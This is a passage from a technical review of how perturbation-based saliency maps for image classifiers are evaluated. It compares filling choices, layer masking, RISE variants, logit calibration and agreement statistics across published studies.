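Picard and colleagues measured the effect directly on a real network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They applied more than 15 attribution methods and scored about 14,000 explanations with 11 fillings. Five were plain colours: zero, a random colour, the mean and the median of the dataset, and the mean of the image. Two were kinds of noise, two shuffled the image's pixels, and two scrambled its frequency content.

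The deletion ranking of the methods changed greatly from one filling to another, so a developer could make a method look better by choosing a suitable filling. Deletion rankings were equally unstable for a vision transformer tested with nine fillings and 6,000 explanations. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score did not make the rankings stable either.

On ResNet-50, insertion rankings were stable, and much more so than deletion rankings. On the transformer, they depended much more on the filling and were only slightly more stable than deletion rankings. Picard and colleagues argue that the stability on ResNet-50 is misleading. At each step, they measured how far the image was from the training data, using the distance between its features inside the network and those of the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data,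 while most of the deletion score came from images close to it. An insertion test starts with nothing but filling, so maps that quickly make the image look normal again score well, and they may do so whatever the filling is.

The 80% figure partly follows from the shape of the curves. A good deletion curve falls early, so most of its area comes from nearly intact images. A good insertion curve rises early and stays high while much of the image is still being filled in. The figure also measures where the area accumulates, whereas a ranking of two methods depends on where their curves differ. The figure is a good reason to distrust the stable rankings, but it does not prove them wrong.

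Breast MRI scans show a different effect, in which a harsh filling hides the differences between methods. Poolpol and colleagues tested the same maps of their transformer with four ways of masking. These are the deletion scores, where lower is better:

| Map | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Patches masked inside the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
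| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black filling, the two best methods barely beat the random map, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, did slightly worse than random. With masking inside the transformer, all three were clearly better than random. The black and white values were ten standard deviations from the mean, outside the range of the test scans, so ordinary black filling may distort the results less. The order of the two best methods also changes across the columns, but their confidence intervals always overlap, so those changes mean little.

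### Removing information without making the image strange

A good filling should remove the evidence while keeping the image similar to the network's training images. Picard and colleagues measured removal by how far the average logits fell, and similarity by the distance to the nearest training image. None of the 11 fillings did well on both measures. Those that removed more evidence also moved the image further from the training data.

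They conclude that what counts as an empty image depends on the network, and they construct a separate filling for each one. An optimiser adjusts an image until the activations just before the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible:

minimise over φ: the squared size of the activations for the image with wave strengths r and phases φ

The replacement image is written as a sum of waves. Their amplitudes r stay fixed at the dataset average, which keeps the image somewhat like a photograph, and the optimiser changes only the phases φ, which set where the peaks fall. If the activations reach zero, the logits equal the last layer's biases. The resulting images differed widely between nine networks trained on ImageNet. For the networks tested, they combined removal and familiarity better than the fixed fillings did.

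This is a sensible idea, but the optimisation targets nearly the same quantities as the evaluation, so the better trade-off was to be expected and doesn't show that tests using this filling rank saliency maps more correctly. Another limitation is that the zero activations are for an image made entirely of filling, whereas the picture halfway through a deletion test is a patchwork of photograph and filling with edges between them. Nothing guarantees that the filled half is neutral there. The constants in the last layer may also favour some classes. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the optimiser may not find the best image.

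### Inpainting the gap

Inpainting can avoid strange images by using a generative model to fill a hidden region with something that belongs there, but Picard and colleagues object that it can give a faithful map a poor result. Their example is a classifier that labels huskies by the snow around them. A faithful map ranks the snow first, so the deletion test removes the snow first. The inpainting model then fills the gap with snow to match the rest of the scene, and the classifier's score hardly changes, which counts against the map. If a map ranks the dog first, inpainting may replace the dog with more snow, which adds to the evidence the classifier uses.

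Inpainting can also give very different maps similar deletion scores. In another of their examples, one map selected scattered pixels and another a structured region, but the generative model reconstructed nearly the same picture from what remained. The test then depends on the inpainting model as much as on the classifier. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) adds that an image that looks natural to a person is not necessarily close to the training data.

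Inpainting can still be useful despite the snow example. Filling a region from its surroundings tests whether the region contains evidence that the rest of the image lacks, as with the saxophone in prediction-difference analysis. That is worth testing, but it is a different question from whether the network uses the region.

### Masking inside the network

Balasubramanian and Feizi avoid choosing a colour by keeping track of the hidden region through the layers of a convolutional network. Their method, layer masking, works as follows:

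1. Before each convolution or pooling layer, set the hidden cells to zero. Then fill those next to the visible area with the average of their visible neighbours, one ring at a time, until the border is as wide as the layer's filter.
2. Apply the layer as usual.
3. Mark an output cell as visible if its filter covered at least one visible cell, and pass this updated mask to the next layer.
4. When the network averages over the whole image near the end, average over the visible cells only.

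The border prevents the sharp edges that a plain colour creates, and it accounts for most of the benefit. The area under ResNet-50's accuracy curve, averaged over several ways of dividing and ordering the image, was 0.560 with the border, 0.450 with zeros in its place and 0.440 with ordinary grey filling. With layer masking, ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy when half of the image's patches were removed at random.

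High accuracy alone would be weak evidence that a filling method works, because a filling that hid nothing would give the highest accuracy. Layer masking, however, keeps the original values of the hidden pixels out of the calculation. When the mask covered the whole labelled object, average accuracy was also lower than with black or grey filling, as expected if less information leaks through the outline.

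Layer masking also improved LIME maps. For 512 images divided into 16 × 16 patches, hiding the 20 highest-ranked patches reduced accuracy to 0.334 when the map was made with layer masking, but only to 0.609 when it was made with grey filling. Layer masking did better even though the test also filled the hidden patches with grey, which should have favoured the grey-filling map.

Layer masking requires access to the network's layers, which gives up one of the main advantages of perturbation. It also does a small amount of inpainting at the border, so a hidden patch surrounded by snow gets a rim of snow colour. Layer masking is not always the better choice, because some networks are trained on images with grey patches as part of data augmentation, which alters training images to make a network more robust. EfficientNet is one such network, and its area under the accuracy curve for random patches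 was 0.661 with grey filling and 0.561 with layer masking. Training on masked images can thus make a plain filling familiar to a network, but retraining a network for this purpose changes the network that needed explaining.

### Correcting RISE for unfamiliar images

Qiu and colleagues leave the filling alone and give less weight to the scores of strange images. Their version, RISE+, multiplies the class probability for each mask by an "inlier score" s between 0 and 1:

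map = sum over masks of (class probability) × s × (mask)

A second network calculates s from the similarity between the masked image and the class it most resembles. The intact photograph gets 1, a completely grey image gets 0, and other images fall in between. For ImageNet, training this network took 144 hours on four GPUs.

The ordinary deletion score improved only slightly for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, from 0.116 to 0.113, and worsened from 0.187 to 0.212 on Pascal VOC, a smaller photograph collection. Qiu and colleagues also report a corrected deletion score, on which RISE+ does better in all of these cases, but that score multiplies each probability by the same s, so it favors a map that contains the correction.

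RISE+ helped most with the images on which RISE does worst, where the prediction stays the same under almost every mask. On these images, RISE mostly shows which pixels were visible more often by chance. This occurred in about 7% of images, and on those from ImageNet the deletion score for ResNet-50 improved from 0.411 to 0.354. The maps also looked more sensible, and 39 participants who compared maps from the two methods preferred RISE+. But if the class probability is constant, only s varies in the formula, so the map shows which regions make the picture look familiar by the second network's measure and contains no information about the classifier.

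When the same correction is applied to a sliding square, it can make a patch seem important only because covering it makes the image unfamiliar, which is the error the correction was meant to remove. Importance here is the original probability minus the product of the masked probability and s. If covering a patch leaves the probability at 0.9 but lowers s to 0.8, the patch gets an importance of 0.9 − 0.72 = 0.18, although the classifier's output did not change.

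### Correcting the output

MCal, the method of Sridhar and colleagues, leaves both the image and the network unchanged and adjusts the logits. It applies a linear formula,

corrected logits = W × logits + b

where W is a square table of numbers with one row and one column per class, and b is a list with one number per class. The fitting procedure shows the network pairs of intact and masked images, and adjusts W and b until the corrected prediction for the masked image matches the original prediction for the intact one as closely as possible. This fitting problem is convex, meaning that it has no false minima in which the search could get stuck. Because the bias grows as more of the image disappears, Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each masked fraction.

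They tested it with a vision transformer on brain scans, chest X-rays and microscope images of breast tissue, filling the masked areas with black. On the chest X-rays, it reduced the divergence between masked and intact class frequencies from 0.17 to about 0.009, compared with 0.027 for retraining the network on masked images and 0.15 for masking patches inside the transformer. On the brain scans, retraining was the best of the three methods. The weak result for masking inside the transformer suggests that the clear advantage Jain and colleagues found for it on ImageNet may not carry over to every transformer and dataset.

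None of these image tests used a convolutional network. The correction also becomes unwieldy with many classes. It needs 12 numbers for three classes, but about a million for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting and suggest a simpler version with one factor per class.

LIME and SHAP explanations of the brain scan classifier also scored better after the correction on a test of whether the top-ranked regions alone preserve the original confidence. However, the correction is fitted to preserve the model's predictions on masked images, so the corrected model should do better on this test even if the ranking of the regions stays the same. When each masked fraction has its own correction, the score along a deletion curve can also jump from one fraction to the next simply because the correction formula changes.

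The most serious objection to MCal is that it is fitted to reproduce the prediction for the intact scan, even when the mask covers the tumour. The fitting therefore counts every change in the prediction as an error caused by unfamiliar input, just as the deletion score counts every fall as lost evidence. A correction that uses only the logits cannot separate these two causes, because a scan without its tumour and a scan that merely looks unfamiliar can produce the same logits.

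## How much maps and scores change with their settings

The filling is one of several settings that a perturbation method needs. RISE also needs a number of masks, a grid size, a probability of keeping each cell visible, and a random seed. Changing only the seed repeats the measurement with different masks, so any difference between the two maps is sampling error. Changing the filling or the probability changes what the map measures, so two different maps can both be correct. Brunke and colleagues tested both kinds of change in a 2020 workshop paper, using ResNet-50 and ImageNet validation photographs.

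### Three runs of the same method

Brunke and colleagues made three RISE maps of each image, each with its own set of 32,768 random masks, about four times the standard number for ResNet-50. They tracked the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared pixel differences) between each pair of maps as they added masks. They counted an image as converged if all three distances ended below 2,000.

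For a photograph of a bull mastiff, the three final maps looked almost identical, but some pairs were still above the threshold at the standard 8,000 masks. The maps converged for only 389 of 1,000 random images.

The count of 389 depends heavily on the threshold. The researchers placed it at the peak of a histogram of distances for 1,000 random images, and checked by eye that it gave good results. But if a histogram is symmetrical, about half of the images fall below its peak, however good or bad the maps are. A count of 389 is mainly a sign that the histogram has a longer tail on the right. Using four times as many masks would roughly halve the sampling errors, but it would also lower the peak, so a threshold chosen in the same way would pass a similar share of images.

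The threshold of 2,000 also suggests that the researchers rescaled the maps before comparing them, because RISE values lie between 0 and 1, and two raw maps of 50,176 pixels can differ by at most about 224. If the maps ran from 0 to 255, as heat maps often do, the threshold is a typical difference of 9 levels per pixel, or 3.5% of the range, which is fairly strict. If the rescaling also stretched each map to the full range, an image on which no region matters would never pass, because its stretched map would contain only noise.

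A RISE map is an average over masks, so it always settles with enough of them. The failures that Brunke and colleagues describe as divergence therefore show that the usual number of masks is often too small for a stable map.

Other measurements on a convolutional network support this. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) used 500 images on EfficientNet to compare RISE maps made from fewer masks with reference maps made from 10,000. The rank correlation was 0.65 after 1,000 masks and only 0.73 after 7,000. *Making Sense of Dependence*, which used 100 images and a reference of 13,000 masks, also found that RISE settled more slowly than the paper's own method. Both papers were written to promote faster alternatives. Rank correlation also counts the order of background pixels, which may have nearly equal true values, so the highlighting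 of the object can be more stable than 0.73 suggests.

### Why the goldfish map did not settle

One photograph that failed the test shows several goldfish. When each cell was visible with probability 0.5, the three maps still differed widely after 32,768 masks. At a probability of 0.1 they converged, but only near the end of the run. Brunke and colleagues also tried four grid sizes, from 5 × 5 to 11 × 11, and the maps for this image never converged at probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.

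They suggest that when half of the image is visible, at least one fish nearly always is too, so the score stays high under almost every mask. A small calculation supports this. Suppose there are five fish, each mask shows or hides each fish independently, and the network gives a score of 1 if it sees any fish and 0 otherwise. With 32,768 masks of zeros and ones, the RISE map has these properties:

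| | Probability 0.5 | Probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Masks that show at least one fish | 97% | 41% |
| Gap between fish and background in the map | 0.031 | 0.59 |
| Noise in the background | 0.0055 | 0.011 |
| Gap divided by noise | 6 | 54 |
| The same after subtracting the mean score | 23 | 69 |

Lowering the probability doubles the noise but makes the gap 19 times larger. The last row uses the correction described earlier, which by itself makes the fish stand out four times as clearly at a probability of 0.5, with no extra network calls. Brunke and colleagues did not use this correction, so a corrected version of RISE might produce fewer unstable images than they counted.

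The real network behaved less neatly than the imaginary one. It needed almost all 32,768 masks at a probability of 0.1, plausibly because hiding nine-tenths of a photograph also hides most of each fish.

A lower probability also changes what the map measures. At 0.1, the map mainly shows which small regions are enough to produce the label when nearly everything else is hidden. This setting would fail completely for a network that needs all five fish, because only about one mask in 100,000 would show them all. No single probability suits every image, and a user doesn't know in advance how the network combines the evidence.

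### Grid size, patch size and averages

Brunke and colleagues also varied the grid from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 on two photographs of dogs. Finer grids gave the individual animals more distinct peaks. The distance between runs grew with finer grids for the Yorkshire terriers but shrank for the pugs. The researchers found no sign that the best grid size depends on the size of the object.

A map made with a sliding square depends on the square's size relative to the object. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, placed a tennis ball on a plain background and explained the prediction by sliding squares 5 to 53 pixels wide over the image. Squares of up to 29 pixels gave a blank map for a ball 84 pixels wide, because enough of the ball always remained visible. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, large squares marked an area bigger than the ball.

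Poor settings can make a method look worse than chance. In the 2018 RISE comparison, a 64-pixel sliding square had a deletion score (lower is better) of 0.142 on ResNet-50, not far behind Grad-CAM. In the 2021 study that measured convergence on EfficientNet, a sliding patch scored 0.350 on a later version of ResNet-50, while a random ordering scored 0.235. RISE and Grad-CAM each scored only about 0.02 worse than in 2018, so the change of network explains little of the sliding patch's worse score, and the patch settings are a more likely cause.

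Bansal and colleagues measured such effects on 1,735 images, using GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and versions of both trained to resist adversarial changes. LIME maps changed with the random seed. Meaningful perturbation, which searches for a small region that sharply lowers the score when blurred, produced masks that changed with the blur radius, the number of steps and the random starting mask. A stronger blur made the masks more scattered on the ordinary ResNet-50 but more compact on the adversarially trained version.

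Much of this variation was not visible in average scores. Changing the number of superpixels in LIME moved the average insertion score about 130 times as much as changing the seed did. This is partly because averaging over 1,735 images shrinks independent errors about 42-fold, whereas a coarser segmentation can shift many scores in the same direction. Averaging is also why RISE's average scores in 2018 barely varied between runs, so their stability is little evidence that a single map is reliable.

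### New fillings highlight new regions

In their second experiment, Brunke and colleagues made RISE maps by filling the masked areas with black, mid-grey, white, a strong blur, or RISE's usual filling. RISE applies its masks after preprocessing has subtracted the average colour of the training images, so the zeros in its formula act as a dull grey, not black. The researchers used 16,384 masks per map and kept only images whose maps had converged, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the differences.

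In one of their four examples, changing the filling altered how many people the map highlighted. In another, the map highlighted a bird's left wing with one filling and its feet with another. These examples show that large changes can occur, but the researchers selected them and did not report how common such changes are. The LIME experiment by Jain and colleagues, which used eight filling colours, suggests that large changes are not rare.

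Whether such a map is unfaithful depends on the question it is meant to answer. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats an attribution as an answer to "Why f(x) rather than f(r)?", where x is the input and r is a reference input (for a masked photograph, the baseline image). A wing can matter more against a grey baseline than against a blurred one, because the blur preserves its colour and rough shape. The maps from the two baselines could then differ and each still be faithful to its own comparison. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) makes this point about different reference distributions, each of which is "the right answer to a different question".

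This defence has limits. *The Explanation Game* (2019) argues that the person who wants the explanation should deliberately choose a reference that poses a specific question, and notes that a feature's attribution can change sign between references. Few people who ask why a network recognised a bird want to know how its output would change if a grey patch covered the wing. A map made with a default grey fill answers that second question, and most heat maps are presented without stating this. The network may also respond to the grey patch as an object, and the map then shows the effect of adding the patch as well as the effect of losing the wing.

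Some images, unlike most photographs, have a natural reference value. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, studied maps of semiconductor wafers in which each pixel marks a working chip, a defective chip or the background. Zero means background, so filling a region with zeros has a definite meaning, although a hole in the middle of a wafer is still unusual.

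### RISE against Grad-CAM

The third experiment compared RISE with Grad-CAM on single images using MoRF, which removes the most relevant pixels first. For a photograph of a flamingo, RISE scored better when blur replaced the removed pixels, but Grad-CAM scored better when grey replaced them, even though RISE had used grey to produce its map. With a linear model, RISE could not score worse than Grad-CAM when grey is the filling, because its pixel order would be the best possible one for grey.

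Brunke and colleagues also report that, with blurred filling, RISE scored better than Grad-CAM under MoRF but worse under LeRF, which removes the least relevant pixels first. These results need not conflict, because MoRF measures how well a map identifies necessary regions, while LeRF measures how well it identifies sufficient ones. Even with an ideal filling, a map can do better than another on one test and worse on the other.

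A reversal on one flamingo image does not show that an average over thousands of images would also reverse. Picard and colleagues later settled that question for the deletion metric, using more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs.

The winner can also depend on the dataset. Jia and colleagues ran RISE with identical settings on the wafer maps and on photographs of industrial products, some of them defective. These are the deletion scores with zero filling, where lower is better:

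| Network | Wafers: Grad-CAM | Wafers: RISE | Products: Grad-CAM | Products: RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with attention modules | 0.486 | 0.091 | 0.413 | 0.886 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.130 | 0.671 | 0.938 |

RISE won easily on the wafers but clearly lost on the products. Finer mask grids did not help, as the two networks still scored between 0.839 and 0.960 on the products. A possible reason is that the filling looked like a defect. The insertion scores of RISE on the product photographs were 0.905 and 0.937, so the networks remained confident that a product was defective for most of the deletion and insertion tests. If the filling did look like a defect, nearly every mask would have received a high score, as with the goldfish, leaving little signal to separate from the noise. Jia and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a property of the combination of network, explanation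 method and perturbation, not of the explanation method alone.

### Should anyone use these methods?

Brunke and colleagues conclude that the available perturbation methods "should not be used in practice", but their evidence is thin for such a broad claim. They tested one network and one way of making maps, and their results on fillings and MoRF come from a few chosen images. The convergence count covers more images but depends on an arbitrary threshold.

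Larger experiments on LIME, meaningful perturbation and deletion rankings confirm much of the worry that maps and scores depend on their settings. Basing an important decision on a single map made with default settings would be hard to defend.

This sensitivity to settings does not justify banning perturbation methods. Other methods also have arbitrary settings. Integrated gradients needs a baseline image, and Bansal and colleagues found that SmoothGrad maps change with the number of noisy copies. An engineer who cannot see inside a supplier's network may have no alternative to perturbation. Engineers can also detect many of the problems. A second run with a new seed reveals sampling error, and a run with a different filling reveals dependence on the first. If two maps disagree about a bird's feet, the engineer can cover only the feet with each filling and compare the scores, which takes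 two extra network calls. This test shows how those particular replacements affect the score. It does not explain the whole decision, but it is much more reliable than an unexplained heat map.

### Segmentation, sampling and smoothing

Published methods differ in several settings at once, so comparing RISE with LIME does not show which difference matters. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) separated the methods into parts and recombined them into more than 300 versions, which they tested on AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The tests used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, and required nearly a billion network calls.

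The score is the area under the LeRF curve minus the area under the MoRF curve, in percent, so higher is better. The table shows averages over the networks, segmentations and forms of smoothing. The column names refer only to the formulas that turn network scores into importance values.

| Masks | Number of masks | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, about half hidden | 50 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
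| Random, about half hidden | 400 | 24.1 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
| Random, about half hidden | 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.8 | 24.0 | 25.6 |
| Almost everything hidden or visible | 4,000 or 8,000 | 18.2 | 18.8 | 17.8 |

With thousands of random masks, the three formulas differ by less than two points. This fits the earlier result that LIME with equal weights gives the same ranking as RISE after subtracting the mean score. With only 50 masks, the formula matters a great deal, because LIME and SHAP fit 50 unknowns (49 segment weights and a constant) to 50 observations, and the fit absorbs all the noise.

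Segmentation and smoothing have a moderate effect. Pihlgren and Främling compared a 7 × 7 grid with superpixels, and maps that give every pixel in a segment the same value with maps that blend the values of neighbouring segments. Moving from a grid and no blending to superpixels and blending raised the score from 15.9 to 18.8 for the RISE formula and from 14.9 to 18.2 for LIME. With segmentation and smoothing held fixed, switching between the LIME, SHAP and RISE formulas changed the score by at most about 1.4 points. Segmentation and smoothing therefore matter more than the choice of formula, as the study's title states, but the choice of masks matters even more, changing the score by five to eight points in the last two rows of the table.

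Some of these gains may come from how the test works. The score depends on images with anything from none to all of their pixels hidden, and many of these resemble the random masks. The other sampling scheme uses its first 2,452 masks on images with at most two segments hidden or at most two visible, so it provides little information about half-hidden images. Blending may also help because of how the test removes pixels. If a map gives a whole segment one value, the test has to remove that segment's pixels in an arbitrary order, while a blended map supplies an order. Blending a random map in the same way would show how much of the gain is unrelated to the network.

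The scores also come from a single filling, the mean colour of each image. Pihlgren and Främling chose the difference between the two areas because earlier work had found it more consistent across fillings, but Picard and colleagues tested more methods and fillings and still found unstable rankings. Pihlgren and Främling's study is good evidence that comparing complete methods often leads researchers to credit the wrong part of a method, but it does not establish that superpixels with blended values give the most faithful maps.

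### Random orderings as a check on the filling

The September 2026 breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues shows that a test setting can hide real differences between maps. Filling with black barely separated Grad-CAM from a random ordering, while masking patches inside the transformer's attention computation separated the two clearly.

Grad-CAM's deletion score hardly changed, at 0.347 with black filling and 0.336 with attention masking. Its gap from the random ordering widened almost entirely because the random ordering's score rose from 0.355 to 0.512. The random ordering had scored well with black filling because black patches lowered the model's confidence wherever they fell. Reporting only Grad-CAM's scores would not have revealed this problem.

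The choice of output mattered about as much. Grad-CAM normally explains one class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged its maps over all three classes, using absolute gradients, the deletion score with attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, and the confidence interval of the worse score overlapped that of the random ordering. Comparing Grad-CAM with a method that ignores the class therefore partly measures the benefit of specifying which class to explain.

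A convolutional network has no attention computation to mask. The closest equivalent is Balasubramanian and Feizi's layer masking, which still requires filling in a border. The MRI scores do not generalize either, because the classifier's accuracy was low and the black value was extreme.

Ordinary fillings also often fail to separate real maps from random ones on convolutional networks. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) compared the two kinds of map on ResNet-50, VGG and a two-class version of AlexNet. The deletion test and filling with the mean colour often separated them poorly on all three networks, and so did blur on AlexNet. Yet SmoothGrad ranked first under every ordinary filling on these networks. Agreement between fillings is therefore weak evidence that a ranking is right, especially as SmoothGrad may benefit from ranking scattered pixels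 highly. A deletion score for a convolutional network means little without the score of a random ordering under the same filling.

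## Making rankings of saliency methods agree

A random ordering shows whether a test can distinguish a real map from chance, but not whether two tests, or two photographs, would rank the real methods in the same order. Psychologists face a similar problem when several examiners mark the same candidates, and they use statistics to measure how far the marks agree. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) applied those statistics to tests of faithfulness in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*.

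### Agreement between images and between metrics

Tomsett and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and made four saliency maps for each of the 10,000 test images. The methods were the gradient map, gradient × input, Deep SHAP (a fast approximation of Shapley values), and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation). As a control, they made a fifth map with an edge detector, which does not use the network.

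Two of the metrics were the average drop in the class score (AOPC) after replacing up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, with either the most relevant pixels first (MoRF) or the least relevant first (LeRF). The third was the correlation between each pixel's value in the map and the drop in score when pixels were replaced one at a time. The replacement was either the dataset's mean colour or random colours.

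To measure agreement between images, they treated each image as an examiner who ranks the methods, and computed Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An α of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, for MoRF with mean-colour filling, partly because the edge detector consistently ranked poorly. Without the edge detector it was 0.37, and with random colours only 0.13.

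These figures are more damaging for single maps than for averages. When every image ranks every method, α is almost the same as the average rank correlation between two images, so the standard Spearman–Brown formula gives a rough reliability for the average of k images:

reliability of the average = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

With α = 0.13, the reliability of a ranking averaged over 100 images is 0.94. An average over thousands of images can therefore be very repeatable and still be little help in deciding which map to trust for one photograph. Rankings may also differ between images because different methods work better on different images, and α cannot distinguish this from a noisy metric.

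Tomsett and colleagues checked whether different methods' scores on a single metric rise and fall together from image to image. Without the edge detector, the average correlation was between 0.47 and 0.67 for MoRF and between 0.13 and 0.18 for the single-pixel metric. A high correlation is not clearly a good sign, because if the network loses confidence on some images whichever pixels the test hides, every map will score well on them.

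Agreement between metrics was weak. The correlation between the single-pixel metric and MoRF ranged from 0.00 for Deep SHAP to 0.34 for the gradient map. For Deep SHAP, the MoRF and LeRF drops had a correlation of 0.77. Because a large drop is good under MoRF and bad under LeRF, this means Deep SHAP tended to do worst in one test on the images where it did best in the other. This would happen if some images were fragile, meaning that their score falls whatever the order of removal.

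The average rankings also conflicted. With mean-colour filling, gradient × input ranked first under MoRF but last under LeRF, where the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best. The edge detector did well on this test of faithfulness, even though its map doesn't depend on the network, because it ranks flat areas of colour lowest, and replacing those with the mean colour removes little that the network could use.

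Tomsett and colleagues stress that one network and one dataset cannot show how unreliable these metrics are in general. A reliable metric could still be wrong, since one that gave the same ranking on every image would have an α of 1 even if it always ranked the edge detector first.

Two metrics can also agree so closely that reporting both adds little. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues compared 14 metrics on nine saliency methods and three dummy maps. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order oppositely, and called metrics potentially redundant when τ exceeded 0.9. On ResNet-50 and ImageNet, two measures of how concentrated a map is had a τ of 0.97, which means they disagreed on only one of the 66 pairs that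 12 maps form. The average and the maximum change in a map after small changes to the image had a τ of 0.91. None of these four metrics measures faithfulness, but a benchmark that includes them all effectively counts two properties twice.

### Forty versions of one test

Blücher and colleagues built 40 versions of the pixel-removal test by combining five ways of filling in the removed pixels, four numbers of superpixels from 25 to 5,000, and two differently trained ResNet-50 networks. The fillings were the dataset's mean colour, content from a random training image, a colour taken from the photograph itself, simple inpainting from neighbouring pixels, and inpainting by a diffusion model, a type of image generator. They ranked six gradient and relevance methods, along with a random ordering, on 100 ImageNet photographs.

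The 40 settings produced 17 different rankings under MoRF and 23 under LeRF. In one comparison of three methods, integrated gradients came first under MoRF and last under LeRF when the filling came from training images. With diffusion inpainting, it came last under MoRF and first under LeRF.

To sort the settings, Blücher and colleagues removed superpixels in random order and measured the area under the class-score curve. This area, R, is the deletion score of a random ordering. They regard a setting as reliable when R is high, because the network then still recognises the original class in the masked images. The choice of filling for the removed superpixels affected R most, with a typical spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of superpixels, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the superpixels. Diffusion inpainting gave the highest R.

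Sorting the rankings by R placed similar ones together. Under MoRF, the rankings agreed completely when R was high, while under LeRF they agreed best at medium values. When R was low, the random ordering beat established methods in both tests. R correlated with the consistency of the rankings at 0.79 under MoRF but only 0.45 under LeRF, where the number of superpixels alone had a slightly higher correlation of 0.53.

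However, R is a doubtful measure of reliability, because a filling that hid nothing would give the highest possible value. R also cannot distinguish a filling that removes the evidence without confusing the network from inpainting that restores the evidence, as with the snow behind the husky.

### The symmetric relevance gain

R also limits how well each test can separate the methods. Blücher and colleagues define the gain over a random ordering in each direction and add the two:

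MoRF gain = R − MoRF area

LeRF gain = LeRF area − R

symmetric relevance gain = LeRF area − MoRF area

Higher is better for all three. (Equation 3 of the preprint mislabels the directions of the areas. A good map has a low MoRF area and a high LeRF area, as the preprint's figure indicates.) Class scores lie between 0 and 1, so the MoRF gain cannot exceed R and the LeRF gain cannot exceed 1 − R. If R is 0.1, no map can gain more than 0.1 under MoRF, so all the methods score close together. R cancels out in the sum.

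The picture with two goldfish and an irrelevant patch shows the effect. An ideal map ranks both fish above the patch, and gets these results:

| | Either fish suffices | Network needs both fish |
|---|---|---|
| Random-order area R | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| MoRF area | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| LeRF area | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| MoRF gain | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| LeRF gain | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Symmetric relevance gain | 0.33 | 0.33 |

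The ranking is equally good in both cases and the symmetric gain is the same, but the MoRF areas differ by a factor of three. Blücher and colleagues give the gain's theoretical maximum as 1 whatever the filling, although a perfect map can fall far short of that, as in this example. If every superpixel contributed equally to the score, all orders would produce the same curve and every map would get a gain of 0.

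Across the 40 settings, the symmetric gain produced 7 distinct rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The scores also varied less. The standard deviation for layer-wise relevance propagation was about 0.10 for the MoRF gain, 0.11 for the LeRF gain and 0.02 for their sum.

Blücher and colleagues then compared a wider set of methods, using 25 superpixels, simple inpainting and the standard ResNet-50. The right-hand column shows the results of their check with the MoRF gain and diffusion inpainting.

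| Method | Symmetric gain | MoRF gain |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, best filling tested | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Shapley values, mean-colour filling | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Gradient map averaged over noisy copies | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Gradient map | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Gradient × input | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Shapley values scored best with simple inpainting in the first column, where the test uses the same filling, and with content from training images in the second. Matching the filling to the test raised the symmetric gain by 0.07, but Shapley values with a mismatched filling still beat every other method on that measure. Blücher and colleagues take this as evidence that the filling does not dominate the result.

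The lead of Shapley values is less secure than it looks in the first column. It shrinks to 0.01 on the MoRF gain, and with mean-colour filling Shapley values fall just behind relevance propagation, which needs only one backward pass through the network. Shapley values also come from hiding the same 25 superpixels that the test removes, whereas the researchers had to average the other maps' pixel values within each superpixel. Small conventions also affect the scores, as ignoring the signs in gradient × input raised its symmetric gain from 0.05 to 0.19.

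### More methods and more fillings

Picard and colleagues tested the symmetric gain more widely, with 12 attribution methods, 10 fillings and 14,000 explanations of a ResNet-50. They found it as unstable as the deletion and insertion scores. They attribute Blücher and colleagues' different result to the use of only fillings that remove little information.

The two results are hard to compare. Picard and colleagues plotted the rankings but did not count them, and a count would favour the smaller study anyway, because seven methods have far fewer possible orders than 12. Swaps between methods with almost equal scores also become more likely as a benchmark adds methods. Picard and colleagues' explanation depends on how one measures removal. If the measure is the drop in the original class score, Blücher and colleagues did include a harsh filling, because content from a random training image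 lowers that score steeply. But such content also adds evidence for other classes, and Picard and colleagues measured removal by how far the logits fall on average.

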